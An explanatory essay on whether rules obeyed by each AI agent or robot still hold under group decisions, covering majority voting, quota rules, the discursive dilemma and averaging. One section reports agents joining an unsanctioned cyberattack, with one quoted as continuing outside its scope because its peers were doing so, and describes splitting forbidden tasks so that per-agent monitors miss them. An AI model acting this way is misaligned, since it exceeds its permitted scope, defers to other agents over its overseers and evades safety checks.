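# Whether rules that each agent obeys still hold when the agents decide together

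## What it means for a rule to survive a collective decision

When AI agents or robots decide something together by voting, bidding, trading or dividing up work, the group can break a rule that every member has kept. Examples from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into one decision, long predate robots. A small example from a hospital ward shows how this happens.

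Three robots look after the equipment on a ward with three exits, A, B and C. Storage is short, so they vote on each exit separately to decide whether to park spare beds and trolleys there. A rule requires them to leave at least one exit clear for patients. The first robot proposes to block A and B, the second A and C, and the third B and C.

| | Block A? | Block B? | Block C? | Exit left clear |
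|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | yes | yes | no | C |
| Robot 2 | yes | no | yes | B |
| Robot 3 | no | yes | yes | A |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | none |

Each of the three robots proposes a plan that leaves patients a way out. But when the robots vote on each exit separately, two of the three vote to block it, so the majority blocks every exit even though no robot proposed doing that.

The same arithmetic applies outside hospitals. In an example from *Lifting Integrity Constraints* (Endriss, 2015), three voters choose among a museum, a school and a metro line when there is money for at most two. Each voter picks a different pair, so all three projects win a majority. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) presents this pattern as a case of the "paradox of multiple elections", in which nobody voted for the winning combination.

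### The question, stated exactly

A *rule* is a condition that separates permitted choices from forbidden ones. Each yes-or-no question before the robots is an *issue*, and a robot's answers to all the issues make up its *ballot*. A *compliant agent* is one whose own proposal, vote or act satisfies the rule when judged without regard to the other agents. In the exit example, the whole ballot must be judged, because a vote to block A neither satisfies nor breaks the rule on its own. An *aggregation method* is any procedure that turns the agents' separate inputs into one outcome, such as majority voting on each exit, an auction, a market or an average.

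A method *preserves* a rule if the outcome satisfies the rule whenever every agent's input does. Let R be the set of choices that the rule permits, let B₁, …, Bₙ be the ballots of n agents, and let F be the method. Then F preserves R if F(B₁, …, Bₙ) is in R whenever every Bᵢ is in R. Grandi and Endriss (2013), in *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation*, call the rules integrity constraints and ask whether a method preserves them, which they call "lifting" them from the individual to the group. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, call the corresponding requirement collective rationality.

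A single list of compliant ballots that leads to a forbidden outcome is enough to show that majority voting does not guarantee the rule. On the ward, seven of the eight possible ballots comply (all but "block everything"), so three robots can submit 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 different lists of compliant ballots. Only six of these lead to three blocked exits (the three ballots in the table, in each possible order), but that still means majority voting fails to preserve the rule. The six lists are not necessarily rare in practice. If every robot has enough equipment to fill exactly two exits, only 27 lists remain, and the same six make up more than a fifth of them.

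Preservation is a relation between a voting method and a rule, so a method can only be called safe for a particular rule. If the hospital keeps the three ballots but lets robot 1 decide alone, A and B are blocked, C stays clear, and the outcome complies. If it instead keeps majority voting and changes the rule to "never block exit A", no compliant robot votes to block A, so no majority can form for it. Grandi and Endriss have worked out exactly which rules majority voting preserves when the number of voters is odd, and the ward's exit rule is not among them. Preservation requires only that the outcome comply whenever every ballot does. An outcome that complies despite a non-compliant ballot, whether by luck or by design, shows a different property, as when one robot votes to block everything and the other two vote to block A and B.

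A group can also break a rule that each member obeys when the members give numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, and who all accept that the third figure is the product of the other two. The first expert's estimates are €116,000, 25 million and €2,900 billion; the second's are €87,000, 39 million and €3,393 billion; the third's are €106,000, 26 million and €2,756 billion. Each expert's estimates obey the rule. The median estimates are €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion, which break it because the first two imply a total of €2,756 billion. The averages break it too, since the average output per worker and the average workforce imply €3,090 billion, while the average estimate of total output is about €3,016 billion. Dietrich and List name merging several AI agents'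 inputs as one place where such problems arise.

### Four kinds of rule

Whether a group keeps a rule depends a good deal on the rule's form. A *single prohibition* forbids one thing, whatever else anyone chooses. For example, to check "Never enter the isolation room", one needs to know only whether a robot went in. *Maintenance, safeguards, and operational features for exit routes*, an American workplace regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), contains another single prohibition, which bars anyone from placing materials or equipment in an exit route, even temporarily. Where that regulation applies, all three robots' proposals violate it from the start, so no puzzle about voting arises.

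A *joint limit* forbids a combination of choices that are each permitted alone. The ward's exit rule is a joint limit. Blocking any one of exits A, B and C is allowed, so a robot that knows only about A cannot tell whether the rule is at risk of being broken.

A *cumulative limit* caps the total harm or risk from everyone's acts. Suppose the ward allows ten robot trips past the beds each night, because more would disturb patients' sleep. If three robots make four trips each, each robot stays under ten, but the patients hear twelve. The line between cumulative and joint limits is not sharp, since with three exits, "keep one exit clear" could also be written as "block at most two". The distinction matters most when acts contribute unequal amounts. A loud floor polisher uses more of a noise allowance than a linen trolley does, so counting yes votes doesn't measure the total noise.

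*Proportionality* requires that expected harm not be excessive in relation to the expected benefit. Waking a ward may be proportionate if a robot is bringing an infusion pump that a patient needs tonight, but not if it is bringing clean sheets. If two robots each set out with a pump for the same patient, each delivery is worth the disturbance when judged alone. Together, they disturb the ward twice for one benefit, because the patient needs only one pump. Judging the deliveries together therefore requires checking whether their benefits overlap, as well as adding up their harms.

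The same purpose can be expressed in more than one of these forms. Suppose a hospital wants its robots not to harm patients, who are *protected parties*, meaning people the rules say must not be harmed. It may write "never enter the isolation room", which is a single prohibition, or "leave one exit clear", which is a joint limit. Majority voting preserves the single prohibition but can break the joint limit. Even if every robot obeys a rule against harming patients, whether the team's decisions also obey it can therefore depend on how the rule is written.

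### How a compliant group goes wrong

In the ward vote, every vote complies with the rules, but the combined decision is forbidden. The count is correct and the robots have not yet moved any beds when it ends, so the fault lies in how the votes are combined. A different aggregation method could have avoided it.

Acts that each comply with a rule can also produce a forbidden result without a vote. Suppose robot 1 parks a bed at A, robot 2 a trolley at B and robot 3 a hoist at C, each acting independently. Any one of these acts alone would have left two exits clear. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives another example, in which a small hacking group does not know the software its target is built on. An AI system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each piece of help is permissible by itself, but together they may make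 the break-in feasible. This can happen with a single agent if it acts several times and someone judges each act separately.

Agents that comply when alone sometimes stop complying once they interact. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, call an agent "safe in isolation" if, working alone, it never asks to run a dangerous program, whatever input it receives. They call a property compositional if a system has it whenever each of its agents has it alone, which is close to preservation with whole agents in place of ballots. In their counterexample, one agent sends a certain number to another and stops. The other runs a dangerous program if that number arrives and otherwise does nothing. Testing them one at a time reveals nothing wrong, since the sender never runs anything and the receiver, when alone, never gets the number.

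An agent may also fail to recognise a forbidden task because it sees only part of it. A robot that refuses to bring a patient two drugs that react dangerously will still bring one if it doesn't know that another robot is bringing the other. Franco and Gershenson describe a software version in which one agent runs a harmless program and passes the result to a second agent, whose program, also harmless by itself, completes a dangerous computation. A monitor attached to either agent has access to only half of the computation and lets it through, even if it would have recognised the danger in the whole. A monitor with access to both agents could at least see the whole computation, but the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety system.

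Something like this has already happened. Franco and Gershenson recount a hacking incident in which one agent opened an unsanctioned message board, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 90% of those active there took part in a cyberattack. They suggest that the behaviour spread between agents through the messages, like an infection. Großmann quotes an agent from the OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The remark suggests that its peers' example influenced the agent, but does not prove that it would have behaved well alone.

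All of these failures can happen without sabotage. In sabotage, some agent aims at the forbidden outcome or is controlled by an outsider, so at least one input breaks the rule or misrepresents the agent's intentions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction when it describes failures that emerge from interactions, through poor coordination, feedback loops and cascades, "rather than from any individual agent or external compromise". The distinction is hardest to make in Franco and Gershenson's two-agent example, because an agent that waits for a particular number before it does something dangerous behaves exactly like one in which an attacker has planted a trigger. A saboteur can also exploit honest agents, for instance by splitting a forbidden task among robots that would each refuse the whole of it. The robots then still obey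 their rules, and the bad intention belongs to whoever split the task.

Incompetence is a separate problem. A robot that believes exit C is clear, when a broken bed is blocking it, may propose to block A and B and so break the rule while trying to keep it. A better camera would prevent that mistake, but it would not change the ward vote, in which all three robots know the rule, see the exits correctly and count the votes correctly. A cleverer robot could keep an exit open for patients by predicting the other two ballots and changing its own. It would then be doing more than complying with the rule, because it would also be correcting for the voting method. If two robots did this at once, they might leave the ward with less storage than any of them proposed.

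### Why the question is practical now

AI systems that work in teams were already on sale in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the same task in parallel, Claude Research, which coordinates several copies of one model, and Claude Code, which hands subtasks to subagents. Such teams need a way to settle on an answer. Most existing systems use majority voting, a judge or consensus, according to the *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025). The review adds that it is sometimes unclear whether different papers mean the same thing by "consensus" or by "majority voting". This makes it harder to tell which rules a team preserves, because that depends on the method.

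Robots do share hospital buildings, though the vote on exits is invented. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) describes robots that use the same corridors and lifts as people; at Danbury Hospital in Connecticut, the service lifts carry the sign "Robot Has Priority". The paper also cites pilots of a logistics robot in three European hospitals. *HMR-ODTA* (2025) sets out an auction for mixed teams of hospital robots, in which one robot announces each new service request to the others and each robot's bid depends on its own schedule.

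Tests of single agents do not establish how such a team will behave. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in which every agent passes its own evaluation but the system still fails in deployment. It proposes assembling all the agents in a sandbox, in the configuration in which they will work, and letting them interact over many rounds, because such failures often take time to emerge. This is sound advice, but a trial of the whole team can also miss failures. If each ward robot picked one of its seven compliant ballots at random, there would be about a 70% chance that every one of twenty trial votes left at least one exit clear. The hospital might then conclude that it could trust the robots with the doors.

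## Which rules majority voting preserves

When a hospital's robots vote on one issue at a time, whether majority voting preserves the hospital's exit rule depends only on the rule's logical form. The hospital can therefore work out the answer by hand before the robots arrive, without running trial votes.

Grandi and Endriss provide a framework for this in *Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints*. Each ballot is a row of ones and zeros, with one entry for each issue and 1 for yes. A robot that wants to block exits A and B and leave C clear submits (1, 1, 0). The rule, called an integrity constraint, is a logical formula about the entries. For the ward it is ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃), which means "not all three issues pass". An issue passes if more than half of the ballots have a 1 for it, regardless of their other entries.

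### Writing a rule as clauses

To put a rule into a standard form, we take each ballot it forbids and state that at least one of its answers must be different. Each such statement is a *clause*, a statement that at least one of several conditions holds, where each condition is a yes or a no on one issue. The *size* of a clause is its number of conditions. Joining the clauses with "and" gives the original rule, because a ballot complies exactly when it differs from every forbidden ballot.

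The ward's exit rule forbids only (1, 1, 1), so it needs one clause: "A stays clear, or B stays clear, or C stays clear". A stricter rule, "block at most one exit", forbids four ballots and so produces four clauses of size three, but shorter clauses can replace them. Only (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) block both A and B, and the clause "A stays clear, or B stays clear" excludes both ballots. Repeating this for the other pairs of exits leaves three clauses of size two.

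An "if ... then" rule can also be written as a clause. For example, "If the robots block A, they put up a sign there" is equivalent to "The robots leave A clear or they put up a sign there."

| Rule | Shortest clauses | Largest size | Does majority voting preserve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never block A | not A | 1 | yes |
| If you block A, put up a sign | not A, or sign | 2 | yes |
| Block at most one exit | (not A or not B) and (not A or not C) and (not B or not C) | 2 | yes |
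| If you block both A and B, put up a sign | not A, or not B, or sign | 3 | no |
| Leave at least one exit clear | not A, or not B, or not C | 3 | no |

The last column follows from a theorem that, with an odd number of voters, at least three, majority voting on each issue preserves a rule if and only if the rule is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses with at most two literals each. Grandi and Endriss prove the theorem, which also appears in their *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation*. Grandi describes it as the counterpart of a 2007 result by Nehring and Puppe about sets of logically connected judgments. Logicians knew the mathematical core before 2007. In *Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains* (2019), Díaz, Kirousis and colleagues credit Thomas Schaefer with the version for three ballots at a time.

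### Why two conditions are safe

A voting method that preserves each clause of a rule also preserves their conjunction, so it is enough to check one clause at a time. This is because a ballot that satisfies the whole rule satisfies each clause, and an outcome that satisfies each clause satisfies the whole rule.

A clause of size one fixes the answer to one issue. If every voter obeys the clause, they all give that answer, so the majority does too.

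Suppose every ballot satisfies a clause of size two, "X or Y", but the outcome breaks it. Then a majority of the voters failed X, and a majority failed Y. With n voters and n odd, each majority has at least (n + 1)/2 members, so their sizes add up to at least n + 1. There are only n voters, so at least one belongs to both majorities. That voter's ballot fails both X and Y, which contradicts the assumption that every ballot satisfies the clause. The outcome therefore cannot break it.

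On the ward, three majorities formed: robots 1 and 2 for blocking A, robots 1 and 3 for blocking B, and robots 2 and 3 for blocking C. Any two of these share a robot, as any two majorities must, but no robot belongs to all three, so the overlap argument fails. The other half of the theorem shows that no other argument could succeed here.

### Why three conditions are too many

A forbidden combination is a set of answers to one or more issues that no compliant ballot contains. It is minimal if removing any one answer leaves a set that some compliant ballot contains. In the ward example, "yes to A, yes to B, yes to C" is minimal because a robot may block any two of the exits. Every forbidden ballot contains a minimal forbidden combination, which one can find by removing answers one at a time until removing any other would leave a set that is not forbidden. A rule is therefore equivalent to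 the clauses that exclude its minimal forbidden combinations. If clauses of size two cannot express the rule, at least one of those combinations contains three or more answers.

Grandi uses such a combination to build a vote that breaks the rule:

1. Pick three of the answers in the combination.
2. Let the first voter give every answer in the combination except the first of the three. Because the combination is minimal, the voter can fill in the rest of the ballot so that it complies.
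3. Let the second voter do the same with the second answer, and the third voter with the third.
4. If there are more voters, let them repeat these three ballots in turn.

With three voters, two support each of the three chosen answers, and all three support every other answer in the combination. The majority therefore adopts the whole forbidden combination. The same happens with five voters, where at most two disagree with any one answer, and with seven, where at most three do. Applying the recipe to the ward produces the three ballots that blocked every exit.

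The condition in the theorem doesn't depend on the number of voters, so a rule that majority voting always preserves among three robots is also preserved among 301. A hospital with a list of its compliant ballots can test the rule by taking the majority of every three ballots on it and checking that the result is also on the list. If the rule passes, an algorithm can compute suitable clauses in time polynomial in the length of the list, according to Díaz and colleagues. But the list may be long, because twenty issues allow about a million ballots.

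Only the size of the clauses after all possible shortening matters, and facts about the building can shorten them. Suppose that the only way to exit C leads past exit B, so that a bed at B also blocks C, and that every ballot has to reflect this. C can then be clear only if B is clear, so the clause "A clear, or B clear, or C clear" shrinks to "A clear, or B clear". Every clause now has size two, so three robots can safely vote by majority on the same three exits with the same instruction to leave one clear.

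### Applying the theorem

Rules that forbid a single action are the easiest to preserve, and they don't require majority voting. Endriss states that a method preserves all rules made up of single required answers if and only if it respects unanimity, meaning that it adopts any answer that all the voters give. Any sensible voting method does this, including majority voting. If a rule forbids robots to enter the isolation room and none of them votes to enter, such a method keeps them out.

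Rules of the form "if A, then B" hold under more conditions than the overlap argument shows. Every compliant robot that votes for the blockage also votes for the sign, so the sign gets at least as many votes. If the blockage passes, the sign therefore passes too, even with an even number of robots or a different quota, as long as both issues have the same quota.

A rule loses this protection once it has a second condition. In *Empirical Evaluation of Collective Rationality for Quota Rules in Judgment Aggregation*, Gieske, van der Pol and Endriss imagine five robots that run a congress centre and vote on whether it is warm, whether it is busy and whether to switch on the air conditioning. The rule is that if it is warm and busy, the air conditioning goes on. Four robots vote that it is warm and three that it is busy, but only two hold both opinions, and only those two vote for the air conditioning.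 The majority result is that the centre is warm and busy but the air conditioning stays off, which breaks the rule even though each robot obeyed it. Rankings have the same problem. Anyone who ranks task 1 above task 2, and task 2 above task 3, must rank task 1 above task 3, and this requirement is a clause of size three. Majority votes on pairs of tasks can therefore form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785.

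The table shows that majority voting breaks "leave at least one of the three exits clear" but preserves the stricter rule "block at most one", which a safety officer might not expect. In general, if there are more than j exits, a rule that lets robots block at most j of them has minimal forbidden combinations of j + 1 exits. Majority voting therefore preserves a cap of one but not any looser cap. The hospital could protect its exits by tightening the rule, but it would lose the storage space at a second exit.

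### Outcomes that nobody voted for

When a vote breaks a rule that every ballot obeyed, the winning combination of answers must be one that no voter submitted. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) studies a broader version of this problem, in which the winning combination receives the fewest votes of all the possible combinations. Grandi connects the two problems by showing that whenever the outcome matches nobody's ballot, it breaks some rule that all the ballots obey, even if only the artificial rule "choose one of the combinations that somebody submitted".

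Real elections come close to this. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, examines the ballots of nearly 1.7 million people in Los Angeles County in November 1990. Three propositions would have authorised borrowing for the environment, one each for forests, water projects and parks. In the county, the forest and park measures won and the water measure lost. Only 5.9% of the voters had chosen that combination, while 25.8% had voted yes to all three and 25.3% no to all three. Because about 99,000 people had voted for the winning combination, the result broke no rule that all the voters had kept, but it shows that counting issues separately can pick an unpopular combination in a large electorate. The paradox was more severe across all 28 statewide propositions on the ballot, which is not very surprising, since 28 yes-or-no questions allow about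 268 million combinations, far more than there were voters.

Their explanation for such results also fits the ward. A voter may support several bond issues but worry that the state's credit rating will fall if all of them pass. When each issue is voted on separately, this voter cannot support one on condition that another fails. Similarly, Robot 1 is willing to block A and B only because it expects C to stay clear, but its votes to block A and B count whether or not C is blocked.

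### Raising the quota

The hospital can keep the rule and instead require more votes before the robots block an exit. An issue's *quota* is the number of yes votes it needs. A short counting argument gives the minimum quota needed to preserve a joint limit.

Suppose that n robots vote on k exits and that at least one exit must stay clear. A compliant robot votes to block at most k − 1 exits, so all the robots together cast at most n(k − 1) votes for blocking. If every exit has a quota of q, then blocking all k of them takes at least kq votes. The robots cannot do it if kq is greater than n(k − 1), in other words if

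q > n(k − 1)/k.

No lower quota is safe, because if the robots take turns to leave each exit clear, every exit receives at least n(k − 1)/k votes, rounded down. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proves a general version, in which k is the size of the largest minimal set of propositions that cannot all be true together.

With three robots and three exits, q must be greater than 2, so blocking an exit must take a unanimous vote. With nine robots, q must be greater than 6. A threshold of seven works because blocking all three exits would take 21 votes, and nine robots that obey the rule can cast at most 18. If only six votes were required, all three exits could be blocked, because three robots could propose blocking A and B, three A and C, and three B and C, which gives each exit six votes.

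| Robots | Quota for 2 exits | Quota for 3 exits | Quota for 5 exits | Quota for 10 exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 30 | 16 | 21 | 25 | 28 |

Unanimity is necessary when there are at least as many exits (k) as robots (n). With a quota of n − 1, the group can overrule a single objector, so each robot could object to a different exit and be overruled.

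The theorem leaves out even-sized groups because their votes can tie, and whether such a group preserves a rule can depend on how ties are resolved. Suppose a tie leaves an exit clear, so that four robots need three votes to block one. Blocking all three exits would take nine votes, but four compliant robots can cast at most eight, so simple majority voting keeps at least one exit clear. Dietrich and List identify groups of two and four as exceptions of this kind. Five compliant robots can block all three exits, because each exit still needs three votes and the robots can cast ten. If a tie blocks the exit instead, four robots can break even the size-two rule "never block both A and B" when two vote to block only A and two vote to block only B.

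High quotas protect exits by preventing decisions. On the ward, each exit had two votes, so under unanimity the robots would have blocked none, although every robot wanted to block two. If three robots each choose at random among the three compliant pairs of exits, they block 0.89 exits on average under unanimity. Dietrich and List criticize unanimity in general because it leaves a great deal undecided, although it never produces a contradiction. Gieske and colleagues add that a group may never reach the level of agreement that a safe quota requires.

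The hospital can recover much of the lost storage by setting a different quota for each exit. Under Dietrich and List's general condition, the quotas for n robots and k exits must add up to more than n(k − 1). For three robots and three exits, the sum must be at least seven, so quotas of 3, 2 and 2 satisfy the condition, as does unanimity on every exit. The hospital could then require unanimity to block A, perhaps because it is the widest exit, and a simple majority to block B or C. In the original vote, the robots would have blocked B and C and left A clear. If each robot voted to block a random pair of exits, they would block 1.78 exits on average, twice as many as under unanimity, and never all three.

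For some combinations of rules, no quota preserves every rule. Suppose the ward is so short of space that the robots must also block at least one exit. Three of the nine robots might propose blocking only A, three only B and three only C. Each exit then has three votes, so a quota of seven blocks none of them and leaves no space for the beds. A quota of three would guarantee a blocked exit, because nine robots that each vote for at least one exit must give some exit at least three votes, but it is too low to guarantee a clear one. Setting a different quota for each exit doesn't help. Grandi and Endriss show that a rule requiring at least one of k issues to pass needs quotas that add up to less than n + k, unless some issue passes regardless of the votes. For nine robots and three exits, the quotas can total at most 11, whereas the rule about leaving an exit clear needs at least 19. The hospital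 would have to decide in advance whether to block a particular exit, or stop counting the votes for each exit separately.

### How often majority voting fails

Without the higher quotas, the risk depends on how the robots choose. Suppose again that there is enough equipment to fill exactly two exits. If each of three robots independently picks one of the three compliant pairs at random, the majority blocks every exit in six of the 27 possible votes, or 22% of the time. If the robots vote every night for a week, the chance that they block every exit at least once is 83%.

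A larger team is less likely to keep an exit clear, because more than half of the robots must vote to leave it clear and on average only a third do.

| Robots | Chance that the majority blocks all three exits |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 9 | 57% |
| 21 | 83% |
| 51 | 98% |

As the number of robots grows, the share voting to block each exit settles near two thirds, so the group almost certainly blocks every exit. Because no robot makes an error, adding robots does not cancel out individual errors, which is a common reason for adding voters to a group. It only reduces the chance of an uneven split that leaves an exit open.

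A different assumption about the ballots reverses this result. If the robots choose at random among all seven compliant ballots, including those that block one exit or none, each exit appears in only three of the seven. In a very large team, support for blocking any given exit is therefore near 43%, short of a majority, and the chance of failure approaches zero as the team grows. The risk depends on how close the robots' proposals come to the limit. A team often breaks the rule when its robots use everything the rule allows them, but seldom does when they have little to store.

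The same point makes the experiments of Gieske and colleagues less reassuring. They simulated 50,000 votes for each setting. They drew a "correct" ballot at random from those that obeyed the rule, and each agent copied every answer with a fixed probability of getting it right. If the agent's ballot broke the rule, it was drawn again. In one experiment, ten agents voted on four issues under a rule that at least one must be accepted. Only quotas of up to three votes guarantee that the outcome obeys this rule, but almost all outcomes obeyed it with quotas of up to five, even when the agents' ballots were completely random. Outcomes complied even more often when rules mixed "yes" and "no" conditions, since a high quota tends to satisfy the "no" conditions and a low quota the "yes" conditions. Gieske and colleagues conclude that designers can set quotas more freely than the theorems suggest. But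 their random ballots were spread evenly over everything the rule allowed, like the seven ballots on the ward, and a joint limit consists entirely of "no" conditions. A team that is always short of storage would not have the same margin.

More encouragingly, they found that violations become rarer as the agents agree more. This matters for teams of copies of one AI model, which are likely to agree more often than independent voters would. If all the copies submit the same compliant ballot, that ballot is the outcome, so no rule is broken. Partial agreement also helps if it is strong enough. Suppose each copy independently votes to block two of three exits, choosing one favourite pair 80% of the time and each of the other pairs 10% of the time. Three copies then block every exit in 4.8% of votes, and nine copies do so in 1.8%. If each copy chooses the favourite pair only 40% of the time and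 each of the others 30%, the failure rate is 22% with three copies and 54% with nine. Adding copies eventually makes the vote safer if more than half of them tend to leave the same exit clear. If fewer than half tend to leave any given exit clear, adding copies eventually makes failure almost certain.

Gieske and colleagues used synthetic ballots, so their results do not show which side of this line copies of a real model would fall on. Copies of the same model may still disagree about the exits. Suppose three identical robots follow the same sensible policy of filling two exits and leaving clear the one nearest their own charging station. If the stations are beside different exits, the robots submit the three ballots from the ward and block every exit whenever they vote. The hospital could avoid this by moving all the charging stations to the same exit.

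## Voting methods that preserve every rule, and what they give up

A hospital cannot foresee every rule its robots will need to obey, and majority voting can break any rule that needs a clause of three or more conditions. A method that preserved every rule would spare the hospital from checking each one. Such methods exist, but under all of them either one agent always decides or the votes on one issue can change the result on another.

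### A vote on the reasons or on the verdict

Suppose three agents must decide whether a robot may push a rattling trolley past someone asleep on a corridor bench. A rule forbids this if the sleeper is a protected party and the noise would harm them. The agents accept the rule but disagree about the facts.

| | Protected? | Would be harmed? | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
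| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's verdict follows from its own reasons, but the majority holds both that the trolley would harm a protected person and that the robot may push it anyway. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this pattern the discursive dilemma. They take it from legal scholars, who had noticed it in courts where three judges vote on whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable.

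The agents can avoid the contradiction by voting on fewer questions. They forbid the act if they vote only on the two reasons and derive the verdict, but permit it if they vote only on the verdict. Under an "and" rule like this one, voting on the reasons is always at least as strict as voting on the verdict, because any majority that finds the act forbidden consists of agents who affirm both reasons, so each reason also has a majority.

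Voting separately on the conditions for a decision can produce a result that every voter rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers will give up a pay rise for a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker denies a different condition, so all three reject the sacrifice. But two of the three workers accept each condition, so a vote on the conditions commits them to the sacrifice.

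With an "or" rule, voting on the verdict is instead the more restrictive method. Suppose the rule forbids an act if it would injure a patient, expose medical records or block a fire door, and each of three agents notices a different one of these hazards. All three conclude that the act is forbidden, but each hazard gets only one vote, so a vote on the reasons permits it. A hospital that wants to err towards restraint should therefore have its robots vote on the reasons for an "and" rule and on the verdict for an "or" rule.

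Restraint leads to false alarms. Suppose nine agents apply the trolley rule, and each judges each of the two reasons correctly 60% of the time, independently of the other reason and the other agents.

| The facts | Vote on the reasons forbids | Vote on the verdict forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Protected and would be harmed | 54% | 19% |
| Protected but would not be harmed | 20% | 4% |

An agent that is right 60% of the time about each of two reasons recognises a forbidden act only 36% of the time, because it has to be right about both. Voting on the verdict therefore misses most forbidden acts, and adding more equally accurate agents makes it miss even more.

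### The List–Pettit theorem

Voting only on the reasons means treating some issues differently from others. List and Pettit prove that a group cannot avoid the dilemma without some such concession. Their theorem concerns two or more agents who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. In the trolley case, P is "the sleeper is protected", Q is "the noise would harm them", and the negation of "P and Q" is "the act is permitted". The theorem sets three conditions on the method:

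- *Universal domain.* The method accepts every combination of ballots, as long as each ballot is rational.
- *Anonymity.* Exchanging the agents' ballots among them does not change the outcome.
- *Systematicity.* The group's answer on a proposition depends only on the agents' answers on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

A rational ballot is complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). No voting method that meets the three conditions always produces a rational outcome.

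The proof uses the three ballots in the trolley table. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts an answer can depend only on how many agents support it. "Protected", "would be harmed" and "permitted" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it must accept "forbidden" to satisfy completeness, but "forbidden" implies "protected", which the group did not accept. The same proof works for larger odd groups if the additional agents form pairs in which one agent affirms both reasons and the other denies both. In an even group, "forbidden" and "permitted" can have equally many supporters, so the group must accept both or neither.

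The proof doesn't depend on majorities, so changing the number of votes required doesn't help if the same number applies to every proposition. A high enough quota avoids contradictions by leaving some questions undecided, which gives up completeness. List and Pettit warn that a group that can act only when its members largely agree would be in "a state of suspended animation". They regard systematicity as the most debatable condition. In the trolley case, it requires the method to ignore the agents' opinions about the sleeper and the noise when settling the verdict, even though those opinions seem relevant.

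The theorem resembles one Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about groups that rank three or more options. Arrow proved that no method can accept all possible rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only the agents' rankings of that pair, avoid a dictator and always return a proper ranking. A companion paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004), compares the two results. A ranking can be rewritten as a list of judgments such as "task 1 comes before task 2", and Condorcet's voting cycle then becomes a discursive dilemma, but neither theorem follows directly from the other. List and Pettit's version for rankings is more demanding than Arrow's in requiring equal treatment of all agents and of all pairs of options. But it doesn't require the method to respect unanimous preferences, so it also rules out methods that ignore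 them. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) proves a more general theorem, with Arrow's as a special case, about networks of points and arrows. An arrow might mean "comes before" or "attacks this argument".

### Averages and medians of harm

Robots often estimate harm and benefit as quantities, which, unlike yes-or-no answers, can be averaged. A set of permitted estimates is *convex* if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Averaging preserves every rule whose permitted set is convex, because the average of two permitted points lies on the line between them, and mixing in more permitted points one at a time keeps the result in the set.

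Proportionality often takes this form. Suppose the rule is h₁ + h₂ ≤ b, where h₁ is the harm to the sleeper, h₂ is the harm to patients in the next room and b is the benefit of the delivery, all in the same units.

| | h₁ | h₂ | b | Total harm | Within the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
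| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | yes |

All three agents consider the delivery proportionate, but the medians imply twice as much harm as benefit. The averages must comply because the average of the totals equals the total of the averages.

Here the median is too cautious, but it can also be too permissive. Suppose the estimates of (h₁, h₂, b) are (3, 1, 3), (1, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 1). Every agent finds more harm than benefit. The medians are 1, 1 and 3, so the group would approve a delivery that all its members consider disproportionate. The average total harm is 10/3 and the average benefit is 7/3, which correctly reflects the agents' shared view.

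Taking the median of each estimate preserves the rule that harm must not exceed benefit, provided each agent gives only one figure for total harm and one for benefit. At least half of the agents put the benefit at or below its median, and each of them puts the harm no higher than the benefit. At least half of the harm estimates are therefore at or below the median benefit, so the median harm is too. If the harm is split into two parts, each agent estimates three quantities, and the medians can break the rule.

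Averaging fails when the permitted values have a gap between them. Suppose three robots carrying a bed must steer round a pillar. Two propose passing one metre to the left, and the third proposes one metre to the right. The average is a third of a metre to the left, which may take them into the pillar. The median is one metre to the left. When an odd number of agents estimate a single quantity, the median is always some agent's own estimate, so it preserves any rule about that quantity alone.

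Both methods fail on rules that contain a product. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts agreed that total output is output per worker times the number of workers. Their average estimates broke this rule because the expert with the highest estimate of output per worker had the lowest estimate of the number of workers, and vice versa. When two quantities vary in opposite directions across agents, the average of the products is lower than the product of the averages.

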